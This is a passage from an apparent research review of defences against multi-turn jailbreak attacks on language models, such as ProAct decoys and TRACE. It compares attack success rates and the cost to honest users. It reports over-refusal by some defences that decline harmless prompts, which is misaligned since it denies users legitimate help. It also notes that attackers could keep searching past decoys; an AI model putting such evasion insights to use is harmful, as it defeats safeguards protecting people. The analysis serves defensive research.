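Zhao and colleagues also report success rates below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, but 18 of those 48 were already below 5% without the defence. Most of the main results for one goal set, AIR-Bench, come from a sample of 100 goals. When they ran all 3,817 goals on GPT-OSS 20B with the defence in place, X-Teaming succeeded on 29.7%, compared with 11% in the sample. That was still well below the 88.7% success rate without the defence.

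ProAct is probably less effective against X-Teaming because ProAct acts only after a refusal. If an attack succeeds without being refused, it never triggers a decoy.

Most of the protection also depends on the attacker stopping at a decoy. In the AIR-Bench tests of X-Teaming, decoys ended 79% to 95% of the failed attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, for example, X-Teaming succeeded on 96% of goals without ProAct and 23% with it. If every search that a decoy ended had instead continued and succeeded, the success rate with ProAct would have been 89%. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker that knew about the decoys and kept searching.

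The decoys may also have looked more convincing in these tests than they would elsewhere, because GPT-4.1-mini served as the attacker, its judge and the models inside ProAct. In a separate check that partly addresses this concern, GPT-5 rated 100 decoys at 4.52 out of 5 on average for compliance with the harmful request, slightly below GPT-4.1-mini's 4.80.

Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help attackers improve. They cite a set of PAIR attacks against an input filter, in which 12% had succeeded by the first step and 100% by the fifth. But the set appears to contain only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the figure had to reach 100%. The numbers also don't measure how much the refusals helped, because there was no comparison attack that ignored them.

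Other defences also alter replies. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes one in which several agents mislead the attacker. The paper illustrates how the system recognises growing hostility with a constructed three-turn dialogue, which can't establish how often it would mistake an honest user for an attacker. D-Judge, which Wei and colleagues mention briefly, rewrites replies while preserving their meaning, so it should do less harm when the user is honest.

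Decoys also cause a problem for testers, because a branching test that relies on an automated judge will record them as successes. A provider should test the target with decoys off, and have people check the apparent successes when decoys are on.

### The cost to legitimate users

TRACE's list of suspicious signs includes academic pretexts, fictional framings and continued pressure after a refusal. Researchers and novelists show the same signs. The model weighs them against an innocent reading of the conversation. This is sensible, but a defence of this kind needs to be tested on honest users.

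Miah and colleagues measured how often each defended model fully answered prompts that sound harmful but are not. PHTest contains 2,077 such prompts and XSTest 250.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Average ASR, seven attacks | Full answers, PHTest | Full answers, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 55.1% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| NBF (learned filter) | 50.6% | 82.5% | 92.4% |
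| X-Guard (trained on attacks) | 44.4% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Self-Reminder (added instruction) | 44.0% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Red-Queen-Guard (trained on attacks) | 37.5% | 71.1% | 86.4% |
| STAIR (trained to reason about safety) | 31.4% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

STAIR, the strongest rival to TRACE, fully answered fewer than half of the harmless PHTest prompts. TRACE answered about as many as the undefended model, so a defense can protect better without wrongly refusing more prompts. But these tests use single prompts. TRACE also flagged almost nothing in multi-turn conversations that Miah and colleagues describe as fully benign. None of these tests covers a case like a novelist who spends 30 turns on a murder scene and rewords a request after a refusal.

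Long conversations give a monitor more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag 10% of honest ten-turn conversations and 39% of 50-turn ones at least once. But errors are likely to fall repeatedly on the same people. If a model wrongly refuses 7% of a writer's requests and these refusals are independent, the chance of three in a row is about 1 in 3,000. However, a scene that triggers one wrongful refusal will probably trigger another when the writer rewords the request or explains it in a new conversation. Three refusals are therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than they would be if errors were independent.

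Attackers are also rare. Suppose again that one sensitive conversation in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that a monitor flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users. In 100,000 such conversations, it flags 90 attackers and 999 honest users. Banning everyone it flags would mostly punish honest users, so it is better to use a flag to start a closer check.

Some measurements of how defenses affect harmless use come from guards for tool-using agents, although these guards check an agent's actions against a policy rather than looking for jailbreaks. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guards with similar benefits under attack, so a provider that tested only attacks would have little reason to prefer either. On harmless tasks, however, Tool-Guard raised the average competence score of six assistants by 4.06 points, while Policy-Guard lowered it by 5.92. With Claude Opus 4.8, Policy-Guard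 blocked at least one action in 15.5% of harmless episodes but only 9.6% of hostile ones.

ProAct's tests measure little of the harm it could do to honest users. The two tested targets scored the same on IFEval with and without ProAct, but that benchmark uses ordinary instructions, which a model has little reason to refuse. On sensitive topics, ProAct could replace every wrongful refusal with a decoy. A toxicology lecturer who would have looked elsewhere after a refusal may instead waste time on a convincing fake answer or believe it.

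When TRACE replies cautiously, honest users get neither a refusal nor a decoy. Like other partial answers, these replies might help a branching search choose between conversations, but Miah and colleagues did not test this.

### Using branching tests to train models

A branching test can show where a model's refusals are inconsistent. Testers group the branches by goal and look for goals that the model refused in one framing and answered in another. Two branches that share a history are especially informative, because a difference in outcome comes from either the latest message or the randomness of the reply. Testers can tell which by sending each message several times from that shared history.

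Developers can then train the model to refuse in the branches where it complied. The training data should also include harmless requests in the same framings, paired with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse fiction rather than harmful requests. The defence developed alongside ActorAttack similarly uses two parts of ordinary helpful dialogue for each part of safety data.

It is harder to decide what the model should learn from the turns before the harmful reply. MUSE-D, a defensive training method, covers both the final harmful turn and risky earlier ones. According to *Not All Turns Matter*, MUSE-D often replaces the answers to those earlier turns with refusals, even when a turn is only potentially risky, which may make the model less helpful. That paper proposes a competing method, so its criticism needs independent confirmation.

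TRACE provides the best evidence here that such training carries over to new attacks. The average success rate fell by 84%, from 79.0% to 12.5%, for the five attacks that supplied training conversations, and by 70%, from 64.6% to 19.6%, for the two that did not. With only two new attacks, the difference between these reductions could easily reflect which attacks the researchers chose.

Other defences transferred less evenly across attacks. Red-Queen-Guard comes from work on an attack that presents harmful requests as attempts to prevent harm. Its training reduced ActorAttack's success from 45.0% to 9.2%, but ICON's only from 86.7% to 80.0%. It also made the model answer fewer harmless prompts, so part of its success against other attacks may reflect the model's general reluctance to answer. NBF reduced ICON's success to 7.5% but left X-Teaming's at 85.8%, so testing a defence on only one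 of these attacks could greatly overstate or understate how well it works.

None of these results measures transfer to unseen framings, because a new attack method can use framings that were in the training data. TRACE's training labels already cover academic and fictional settings. A direct test would leave one framing, such as security audits, out of the training data and then run a new branching search that includes it. Testers would measure how often harmful requests succeed and how often the model still answers genuine audit questions. Repeating this for each framing would show whether the model had learned to recognise harmful goals or only the settings in its training data.
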